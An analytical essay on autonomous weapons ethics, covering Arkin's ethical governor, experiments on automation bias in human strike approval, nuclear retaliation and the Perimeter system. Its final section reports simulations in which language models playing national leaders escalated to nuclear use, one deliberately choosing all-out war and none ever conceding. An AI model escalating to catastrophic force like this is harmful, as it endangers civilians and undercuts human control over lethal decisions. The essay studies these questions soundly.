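The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that machines could behave better than soldiers on the battlefield, though not perfectly. His first reason is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot first, because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait, and its commander can sacrifice it if necessary. Engineers can also build it without anger or panic. It could have better sensors, combine reports from many sources faster than a person can, and record violations by the humans fighting alongside it.

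Arkin also cites scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. He believes that it contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and that robots need not have this weakness.

Arkin's evidence on how human soldiers behave comes mainly from a 2006 American military survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. About a tenth reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property without need. Well over a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life or to get important information, and 17 per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. According to Warner and colleagues, fewer than half of the soldiers said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, though Arkin's summary of the same survey implies 55 per cent. Soldiers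 who were angry or had lost a comrade behaved worse, as one would expect from Arkin's argument.

These figures are bad, but they don't show how well soldiers can behave. At the end of 2007, a division in Iraq began giving its soldiers 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training, in which their own leaders discussed film clips with them. One clip, from *Black Hawk Down*, was about judging whether a child is an enemy combatant. Warner and colleagues surveyed one brigade before and after the training.

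| What soldiers reported | Before training (397 soldiers) | After training (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged property without need | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian | 36.0% | 58.9% |

The study had no untrained comparison group, and soldiers who have just heard the right answers may repeat them on a form. The study still suggests that Arkin should compare his robots with well-trained soldiers. Warner and colleagues also found that heavy combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, and that post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once they controlled for combat.

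A deeper problem is that Arkin measures ethical performance mainly by whether fighters obey the law, and the survey counted misconduct. Neither measure counts the people whom soldiers could lawfully have killed but spared. Suppose that soldiers encounter 1,000 uninvolved civilians and 100 child scouts, and wrongly shoot 10 of the civilians and 5 of the scouts. A machine that follows the law as Scharre reads it might mistakenly shoot 1 civilian and deliberately shoot all 100 scouts. It would have a better legal record, with 1 unlawful killing to the soldiers' 10, but it would have killed 101 people who should have lived, compared with their 15. If its makers added an instruction to spare young children, and the instruction worked 95 times in 100, the machine's total would fall to 6. These figures are invented, but they show how much the number of wrongful deaths depends on what people ask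 the machine to do beyond obeying the law.

Arkin even lists some restraint as a weakness. He cites a study of the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of 400 American soldiers fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since doubted the study. If it is roughly right, some of those men may have chosen not to shoot, as Orwell did.

### The ethical governor

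Arkin's team built a prototype of what he calls an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires the weapon, and works through a series of checks:

1. The governor turns sensor readings into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It treats a target as identified only if the robot's confidence exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
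2. It retrieves the constraints that apply. Those based on the law of war stay in a long-term memory, and changing them takes special permission from two people. Those based on the mission's own rules of engagement are in a short-term memory.
3. It checks the prohibitions. If the attack would violate even one, the governor blocks it and tells the operator why.
4. It looks for an obligation, such as an instruction to attack enemy convoys. If no obligation applies, the robot holds fire.
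5. It searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. A table sets how much harm is acceptable for each of five levels of military necessity, rather as casualty limits did in Gaza. If every option would do too much harm, the robot doesn't fire.

A separate component lets the operator stop an attack with something "like a big red butt[on]", as Communications of the ACM describes it.

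The fourth step partly answers Scharre, who assumed that a machine built to comply with the law would kill anyone the law allows it to kill. Arkin's governor requires a human instruction to attack as well as legal permission. It would have let the robot shoot the girl only if someone had written an obligation that covered her, such as "engage enemy scouts". A commander might write such an instruction with grown men in mind.

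The team tested the governor in a simulation with an unmanned aircraft. In one test, the aircraft detected enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. In another, the target was a convoy close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor selected a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

The governor spared the funeral because its constraints list cemeteries as cultural property, whereas many people would want it spared because the men were burying a friend. That prohibition would not have applied if the mourners had met in an open field inside the zone. The simulation also did not test the hardest part of the task, identifying targets, because the aircraft had already identified them with confidence. Arkin calls the work very preliminary and lists telling combatants from civilians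 among the "daunting problems remaining".

### Training weapons in restraint

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, now holds a version of Arkin's view. In 2014 he chaired a commission that thought it impossible to program autonomous weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions in ground combat. He writes that generative AI has changed his mind in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas article adapted from a talk he gave in June 2026.

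Omand thinks the questions an officer asks before a strike are weighted trade-offs, such as between military effect and civilian harm, or between confidence and time pressure. Commanders could assign the weights in advance, and a trained system could apply them when there is no time for a person to act. The system would log the weights so investigators could later see why it fired, whereas a soldier who decides in three seconds under fire leaves no such record. Omand doesn't claim that the machine would be a moral agent, and he holds the commander who set the weights accountable for its mistakes.

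We can apply his proposal to the hidden team. Suppose there are six soldiers, every life has the same weight, and shooting the girl would certainly keep their position secret. If there is a 20 per cent chance that her report would get them all killed, sparing her means 1.2 expected deaths, more than the one death from shooting her, so the system shoots. At 15 per cent, sparing her means 0.9 expected deaths, and the system holds fire. Nobody on a mountainside can estimate such a chance to within 5 percentage points. A commander could give a child three times the weight of a soldier, and the system would then spare her unless the chance exceeded 50 per cent.

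Scharre's soldiers don't seem to have weighed anything of this kind. They may fit McDowell's description of a good person, for whom some considerations are silenced rather than outweighed, so that the advantage of killing a child doesn't register as a reason at all. A commander could imitate this by giving children infinite weight, but then the system could never shoot the twelve-year-old who is firing into the crowd. Omand says the weights must adapt to context, but then a person or a trained model has to judge which weights suit which context, and the weights were meant to capture that judgement.

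The proposal looks better in the settings that concern Omand most, such as a warship facing a swarm of drones. The case for delegation there resembles the case for a ship's automatic guns. He grants that a weapon needs much more ethical understanding in a crowded city than at sea.

### An order given by mistake

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, has more personal reason than most to distrust human decisions. In August 2009 he was leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. He learned from radio intercepts that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and one of them nearly lost his eyesight.

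His account fits Arkin's description of scenario fulfilment fairly well. The intercepts had led everyone to expect the enemy, so the machine-gunners' report may have added little to what the snipers had reported. Ramos agrees that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He is also willing to consider autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean.

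He nevertheless wants a person to decide in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from context and behaviour. He argues that software only compares pixels with statistical patterns: "AI computes; it does not judge." But this account of how software works doesn't establish how well it would interpret such a scene, which researchers can test.

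Ramos's own mistake, like the Minab strike, was factual, so it is little help in settling who should decide once the information is right. The Afghan girl Scharre describes is a more useful case for that question. Ramos prefers that a machine point out contradictions and a person make the decision, but this also depends on a tired officer paying attention to the warning, which officials reportedly failed to do before the Minab strike.

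## Simulated drone strikes: whether human approval adds judgement

Leaving the decision to a person, as Ramos wants, protects people on the ground only if that person judges the strike for themselves. Someone who must press "approve" before each attack might weigh it carefully, or might press the button because the machine recommended it. Several research groups have recently tried to test which happens.

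### Advice from a robot that was guessing

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to act as drone operators. In each of twelve rounds, a participant saw eight grey images, one at a time for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, the participant chose again, and then they either fired a missile or withdrew.

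The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot told them that it could be wrong and that the final decision was theirs. They didn't learn during the task whether they had been right, and they didn't know that the robot's advice was random.

| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
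| Went against their first identification in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, people in the second experiment were right less often than if they had tossed a coin. Their first answers were usually right, and because there were only two possible answers, a robot that disagreed was usually wrong. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than its projection on a screen, and even a plain machine that gave its answer in a text box changed people's minds 65 per cent of the time.

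Some details suggest that this was not blind obedience. Participants kept their first answer more often when they had been confident, when they had been right, and when they had identified the target as civilian. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot at 3.78 out of 5 for the task and themselves at 2.85. It is reasonable for someone who is half sure of an answer to switch if she thinks her adviser is better at the task. The participants' mistake was to overestimate the robot. They did have one clue, which was that the robot disagreed with them half the time. Two independent judges choosing between two answers will disagree that often only if at least one of them is guessing. But a participant who worked this out may well have concluded that she was the one guessing.

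The participants were university and online volunteers, and Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures. An officer has maps and colleagues, and usually knows something about how a system has performed before. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often trained officers would give way. The study does show that a person can state her own view first, take as long as she likes and make the final decision, and still let a useless adviser undo much of her work.

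### A little knowledge of AI

Holbrook's participants showed the automation bias that Amaral feared in the approval of Maven's targets. People can also show algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice when they have good reason to follow it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both biases in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer.

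People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. People with a little more experience relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. If they are right, an officer who has just taken a short course on AI could be a worse reviewer than one who has taken none. The survey is weaker evidence about real experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 people answered its quiz questions about AI correctly.

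In 2025 the researchers gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the algorithm was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the others about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether human or algorithm, had been extensively tested as when it was still in training.

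Kahn and colleagues think the difference may be due to the academy teaching its cadets about AI, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, scoring 77 per cent in the practice rounds. The public scored 52 per cent, only slightly better than guessing. The adjustment takes practice scores into account, but people who can barely do a task have little basis for questioning a machine's advice.

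The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The number of trials suggests that this figure includes people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. Still, rejecting correct advice can be deadly. On the *Vincennes*, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner.

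### Soldiers who distrust the machine

The largest military experiment so far found no automation bias. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when many bystanders would be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

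Shereshevsky objects that legal scholars repeat the rubber-stamp claim so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. His experiment gives good reason to doubt that soldiers automatically trust machines more than people. But it compares trust in machines with trust in people, and an officer who approves whatever a human analyst sends her is also rubber-stamping. The explanations also made people more willing to approve the system's strikes, which is an improvement only if those strikes should have been approved.

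Two smaller Australian experiments found that trainee officers took little notice of AI, whether it was right or wrong. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues played video clips to trainees and asked them to shoot anyone who posed a threat. Some clips had correct computer labels, some had false ones and some had none. The labels made no significant difference among the 54 trainees in the first round, or the 27 in a second round with blurred footage. Groups this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

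What the trainees saw in the clips misled them more than the labels did. In one set of clear clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when a man in military clothing held a rifle, but 32 per cent when he held an oddly shaped camera. Most trainees stayed confident even when they were wrong.

How far people defer therefore varies widely with the task. They seem to defer most when they can't see the answer for themselves and least when they think they can. Long use may also matter, but a twelve-round session can't measure its effect. Defense One (2026) reports a January study from Wharton, an American business school, which found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results. An officer who has approved hundreds of sound recommendations may behave quite differently from a first-time volunteer.

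### Blame without control

A person can also approve an action without feeling that she has decided anything. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions, but an AI system greyed out any it classified as unsafe, so some participants could choose from all six and others from only four, two or one. Participants could also reject all the actions. In the last emergency the drone crashed whatever they did, and the researchers then asked them who was responsible.

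People who had only one action available felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood less about it. People with two actions to choose from felt as responsible as people with six. Participants with one action made the best decisions, because the system always left the right action available until the last round. They rated the developer's responsibility no higher than other people did, so they did not simply pass the blame to the company.

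The screen with one choice closely resembles strike approval, where a person accepts or refuses the system's proposal. But refusing a strike spares the people below, whereas refusing to act in the simulation left the drone in trouble. This may be why participants rejected every option in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

Other people may still blame someone who had almost no control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and, in practice, the people who built it. According to Naughton's *Moral crumple zones*, her examples are the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet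 and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. Police said the driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. She was partly to blame, but her employer had given her the job of watching a car in which she almost never had to intervene.

An officer who approves strikes from a ranked list is in a similar position. If a strike goes wrong, investigators will find her name on the approval, but it may be much harder to find who chose the data, the ranking or the number of targets she had to get through that day. Her signature makes it easy for investigators to stop looking, whether or not anyone can fairly be held responsible.

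### Time, information and the power to refuse

Approval can fail because the approver has no time, has no information of her own, or can't really refuse. These problems need different remedies, though people often propose the same one for all of them, usually more training.

Lack of time is the easiest problem to see. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a pilot who supervises armed drones in combat and receives a rapid list of targets, one of them a civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly tagged, which the pilot may not notice in the rush. The obvious remedies are more reviewers, fewer targets or a minimum time for each, and the Minab calculation showed how many staff these would require. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate for a set period before they see the machine's advice. But more time helps only if the approver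 can use it to find something out. Participants in the Holbrook study could look at the image for as long as they liked and still gave way to the machine, because the symbol they needed to check was no longer there.

A reviewer needs information that the machine did not supply, which the reviewers at Minab apparently lacked. A fresh satellite image, or a colleague who knows the town, can expose errors that the reviewer could not find by thinking harder about the original file.

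Designers have also tried to protect the approver's own view from the machine's influence, usually by proposing that she commit to a decision before seeing the advice. The evidence for this is weaker than its popularity suggests, because everyone in Holbrook's experiments did so and most still reversed themselves when the robot disagreed. The practice would at least let an army check how often approvers change their minds. Another proposal is to show the advice only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite research in which measures of this general kind reduced excessive trust in AI, but the participants were planning healthy meals.

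There is also some evidence that warnings help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that they make people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias, but when Holbrook's robot announced that it was fallible, it had little effect. A general warning mostly tells the approver what she already knows, so it is more useful to name a particular weakness she can check, such as imagery that is seven years old.

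None of these experiments tested whether approvers judge better when they must write down their reasons. Many people would require this, and it sounds sensible because justifying a strike is harder than clicking to approve it. In Faas's experiment, participants in every group explained their decisions after each round, so nobody can tell what difference explaining made. Approvers might also follow the machine and then invent a justification. An army could test the requirement cheaply by asking half its reviewers for reasons during exercises that include false targets.

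An approver with plenty of time and excellent information may still be unable to refuse a strike if her commander counts refusals against her or standing orders require her to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues point out that when orders require this trust, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedure, not with any bias in the operator. This may have been the case in the Gaza units where a listing in Lavender was reportedly enough for approval. Training in automation bias would not have helped officers there if their orders did not require them to check.

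War on the Rocks (2026) argues that institutions which reward speed come to treat judgement as friction. It adds that some options never reach the commander. A list of targets ranked by priority does not include capturing a target or waiting until he drives to work, so an officer can weigh every item carefully and never consider the best course.

Part of the remedy is legal. The European Union's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse an output where appropriate. It also requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as *Beyond Automation* explains for medicine. The Act does not cover military systems, but armies could adopt the same rules. Faas's finding that two choices restored people's sense of responsibility is encouraging, but it measures only a feeling. Faas and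 colleagues warn that designers might add "pseudo-choices", which would make overseers feel responsible for something they still could not change.

### Whether to keep approval

One response is that human approval is a pretence and armies should drop it, because it slows operations, reassures the public without protecting anyone, and supplies a person to blame. Faas and colleagues raise a version of this doubt when they ask whether the law should require oversight when the human adds nothing useful. Without a nominal approver, investigators would have to look at the people who bought the system and set its limits, who are roughly the people Wood thinks have control anyway.

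The opposite response is to keep approval and secure the conditions that make it work. To compare the two, suppose a system recommends 1,000 strikes, 100 of them on the wrong target. An approver with her own information, judging alone, would object to 80 of those 100 and to 90 of the other 900. How many strikes she actually stops depends on how often she defers to the system.

| How often she gives way | Wrong strikes stopped | Sound strikes stopped |
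|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Two times in three | 27 | 30 |
| One time in ten | 72 | 81 |
| Never | 80 | 90 |

Holbrook's online participants gave way about two times in three, and the West Point cadets about one time in ten, though the tasks were very different. Even the approver who gives way two times in three stops 27 wrong strikes, so it would be unfair to call her approval a pretence, and removing her would kill people. She also stops 30 sound strikes, but a commander can usually reconsider those the next day.

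The case for dropping approval gets stronger as the systems improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and the approver trusted the system completely, there would be 10 wrong strikes. With the weaker system, even an approver who never deferred to it would let 20 through. The research that Kahn and colleagues review also found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A good approver would still be useful with the better system because she might stop 8 of the 10 wrong strikes, but she would have to stay alert through hundreds of correct recommendations to find them.

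On the present evidence, armies should secure the conditions for human judgement wherever there is time, and admit when there isn't. A strike on a fixed building can allow time for review, but nobody can review each burst from a ship's gun, so requiring an operator to approve each one would only give the operator the blame for the system's mistakes. To test whether approvers are exercising judgement, an army could add targets it knows to be false to the queue during exercises. Airport security staff already face a similar test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

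People could carefully approve every strike without anyone deciding that a war on the resulting scale was worth fighting. Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany argue that armies have often shown restraint partly because they could find only so many lawful targets. A human team might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. An approver who asks only whether each target is lawful might correctly approve them all. One of their proposals is to presume that an AI-assisted strike is unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

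### Testing the decision itself

Most of these experiments measure whether people get the facts right, such as whether a symbol meant "enemy" or an aircraft was friendly. They can't show how well people judge a strike when everyone agrees on the facts. The Israeli experiment comes closer because it varied the harm to bystanders, but it measured how willing people were to approve a strike, not how well they judged it.

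Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested a moral decision with 62 American military cadets. The cadets first worked for three months with an assistant, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for the rest. They then faced five options in an imaginary war, ranging from one in which all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live (about 6 million deaths) to one in which all the civilians would die and all the soldiers would live (about 4 million).

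After each cadet had chosen, the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answers in that direction. The robot assistant and the human assistant were about equally persuasive. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. One cadet wrote that they did not trust "the morals of a computer".

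The changes are hard to interpret. The advice contained no new facts, so the cadets may have been suggestible. But someone who changes her mind when an adviser mentions the total number of deaths, which she hadn't considered, may be judging well. The study had no group that reconsidered without advice, and everyone heard the two recommendations in the same order.

A better experiment would give experienced officers a file of undisputed facts, such as that the commander is asleep among 20 neighbours and will drive alone tomorrow. The officers would decide, receive a randomly chosen recommendation to strike or hold fire, and then decide again. Some recommendations would come with a good reason, such as tomorrow's drive, some with a bad one, such as that the strike would look impressive, and some with none. Every file would mention the drive from the start, so that no officer had more facts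 than another. A comparison group would decide twice without advice. The officers would also need real alternatives on the screen and would have to serve under commanders they had seen accept refusals.

The researchers could mark verdicts right or wrong only in clear cases, such as a strike that would kill 300 people to hit one lookout. In those cases they would test whether a recommendation to strike persuaded any officers. In borderline cases they would look at what changed officers' minds. The experiment would need nearly 400 officers in each group to reliably detect a fall from 50 to 40 per cent in the share who change their minds. If officers switched as readily for a bad reason as for a good one, their approval would add very little judgement, even if every strike they approved was lawful.

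## Nuclear retaliation: deciding after an attack is confirmed

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite system for detecting missile launches. Oko indicated that an American missile had launched, then four more. Petrov suspected a false alarm because, as he later explained, nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. He waited for corroboration instead of passing the warning up the chain of command. None came, because the alarm had been triggered by sunlight on high clouds.

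Petrov, who is often cited to show why a human should stay in the loop, was judging whether an attack was real. That is a question of fact, and better satellites might have made his judgement unnecessary. It is harder to say what should happen if the warning is true. Even if radar has confirmed the missiles and the first cities have been destroyed, whoever commands the surviving weapons still has to decide whether to fire back.

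While enemy missiles are in the air, a leader may feel pressed to fire before they destroy the country's own weapons. Submarines at sea remove most of that pressure because an enemy can't easily find them. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines, and its arrangements for using them make it unusually easy to examine the moral decision of whether to retaliate on its own.

### The letters of last resort

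Each new British prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, after the head of the armed forces has explained what the missiles can do. The letters tell the commanders what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. They stay sealed on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

A 2008 BBC documentary, *The Human Button*, described four possible orders: retaliate, do not retaliate, place the submarine under an ally's command, or use your own judgement. The letter could give any of these orders in response to the same confirmed fact, that the government is gone. A commander has to establish this before opening the letter, reportedly in part by checking whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

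Politicians have disagreed about whether to retaliate. Denis Healey, who might have had to decide in the 1960s if the prime minister were dead, later said that he would not have retaliated. In 2016 a member of parliament asked Theresa May whether she would authorise a strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people, and she said yes. We can't tell from her answer what she wrote in her letter, since a prime minister who wants to deter an attack has to say yes in public.

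If the letter says "retaliate", the prime minister has already weighed the decision, perhaps years earlier, much as Wood's planners weigh theirs before launch. If a machine carried out the order, the judgement would still be the prime minister's, but the commander would lose the chance to refuse or to notice that the war had ended. If the letter says "use your own judgement", a machine would have to weigh the decision itself.

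### Once deterrence has failed

The threat of retaliation is meant to prevent an attack. Once an attack has happened, firing back can neither prevent it nor bring back the dead, so a commander needs another reason to fire.

One possible reason to retaliate is punishment. The leaders who ordered the attack may deserve to die for it, but they are probably in bunkers. A strike on their cities would kill children, and adults who had no say in the war or opposed it. Fallout and failed harvests would also kill people in countries that took no part.

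Preventing further attacks is a better reason to retaliate, if the enemy has missiles left and the submarine can hit them. Suppose a strike on the remaining bases would kill 2 million people, and a second wave of missiles would kill 10 million. Counting only lives, the strike is worth making if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of stopping that wave. A prime minister can't know these figures in advance, but could use the letter to tell the commander to fire only at missile bases that are still a threat.

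Retaliation might also protect other countries by showing future aggressors that nuclear threats are real. This is the most serious argument for firing when nothing at home is left to save, but it is speculative. Nobody knows what lesson the survivors of such a war would draw, and some might learn mainly that nuclear weapons destroy everyone who relies on them.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that a leader may have excellent moral reasons to intend to retaliate, because the intention prevents war, even though retaliating would be wrong. But a good and clear-headed leader would struggle to form that intention, knowing that she would not act on it. David Gauthier replied in the 1980s that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is rational to carry it out if deterrence fails. That is hard to accept when carrying it out means killing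 millions of people for no further benefit.

The secrecy of the British letters avoids part of the problem, because a prime minister can publicly threaten retaliation while forbidding it in the letter. The threat deters enemies only while they believe that enough prime ministers would order retaliation.

### A retaliation nobody can call off

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how to make such threats believable in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that one way is commitment, or limiting one's own future choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has no reason to hope it will. An automatic retaliation system would make a nuclear threat believable in the same way. It would also avoid Kavka's paradox, because a leader who could never bring herself to fire might still switch on a machine that would.

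Some simple algebra shows when this would help. Let G be what an attacker gains if nobody retaliates, L what he loses if somebody does, and r the probability of retaliation as he sees it. He is deterred if

rL > (1 − r)G, or r > G / (G + L).

If an attacker would lose 99 times as much from retaliation as he could gain by attacking, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter him. Raising that chance from 50 to 100 per cent would then add no deterrence. Automation matters when the attacker thinks the chance is almost zero, for instance because he expects to kill the other side's leaders and cut their communications before they can give an order.

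Soviet planners feared that a nuclear attack could kill the high command before it ordered retaliation, so they built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. Its sensors detect the tremors, light, radioactivity and pressure of nuclear explosions, and it can pass a launch order to missile silos even if the high command's members are dead.

The best-known account of the human role in Perimeter is in David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who worked on the system. According to the book, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but did not build it. In a crisis, leaders first had to activate Perimeter. A small crew in a deep bunker would then check that the leaders had given permission, that contact with them had been lost, and that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. If all three conditions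 held, the crew would launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast the firing order to the remaining missiles.

So people had a role both before the attack and after it. It is less clear whether the crew could use their own judgement or only had to complete a checklist. Other accounts describe a system that could fire with no human involved, and Russia has published too little to show which account is right. The head of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter still existed.

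Schelling's logic doesn't fully explain Perimeter, because a commitment deters only enemies who know about it, and the Soviet Union kept the system secret. Another reason for it, according to Yarynich, was that a leader who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. That would have been useful on a night like Petrov's, and I think it is the best argument for the system. But submarines offer the same reassurance without relying on sensors to detect that the country has been destroyed.

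*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. The experiments measure how people perceive such threats, which is the right measure for deterrence, but they don't measure how safe the systems are.

### When the machine is wrong

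If nobody can call off a nuclear retaliation, nobody can stop one launched by mistake. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian nuclear forces went on high alert for about eight minutes before standing down. A system built so that no frightened or merciful person could stop it could not have stood down. A mistaken retaliation could destroy a country, a far greater harm than even a terrible mistake by a ship's automatic gun.

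Whether automation is worth the risk depends on how many attacks it deters and how often it fires in error. Suppose the chance of a deliberate attack is 10 in 10,000 each year, and an automatic system halves it to 5. Suppose also that there is one serious false alarm a year, and the system wrongly fires on one in a thousand of them. False alarms then add 10 in 10,000 to the remaining 5, so the total annual risk of nuclear war rises from 10 to 15 in 10,000. Over 40 years, the risk would be about 5.8 per cent with the system and about 3.9 per cent without it.

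These numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails on fewer than one false alarm in a thousand, testers would need to run about 3,000 realistic alarms without a single failure. They can now simulate the sunlight on clouds that caused a Soviet false alarm in 1983, but they would have been less likely to think of it before then.

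The danger grows if two rivals both automate retaliation. Suppose the first country's system fires by mistake. The second country's system detects real missiles and explosions, correctly identifies the attacker, and retaliates as designed, even though nobody ordered the attack. A person in its place could at least call the first country to ask whether the launch was intended. Better sensors would not help, because they can confirm that warheads have landed but not whether anyone ordered the launch.

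### Language models in simulated crises

Perimeter's launch conditions are simple enough to write as a checklist. A language model could take much more into account, including whether the attack looks like an accident, so researchers have begun to test what such models choose in a crisis. The practical worry is that the models will shape the assessments and options given to the people who decide on a launch. Nobody in this research proposes letting the models make that decision.

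Rivera and colleagues ran an early study in 2024 in which models, now several generations old, played the leaders of invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports in its summary of the study that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and that in rare cases their arms races ended in nuclear use.

In Payne's 2026 study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The models played against one another and against copies of themselves, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

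At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of an all-out strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

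GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats worked badly, with the opponent stepping back only 25 per cent of the time after an action at the nuclear level.

Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents and unauthorised launches by making some nuclear-level actions more severe. In one of these games it had chosen several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the simulated accident turned them into all-out war. Only the side that had an accident knew it was one, so the opponent treated it as a deliberate attack, as the second country's automatic system would.

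The rules help to explain the escalation, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A player trying to win should therefore escalate, and a human might do so too. Payne reports no human players, so the study can't show whether people would have been more restrained. He also points out that history may make humans look more restrained than they are, because leaders have never used nuclear weapons in a great-power crisis, and that may be partly luck.

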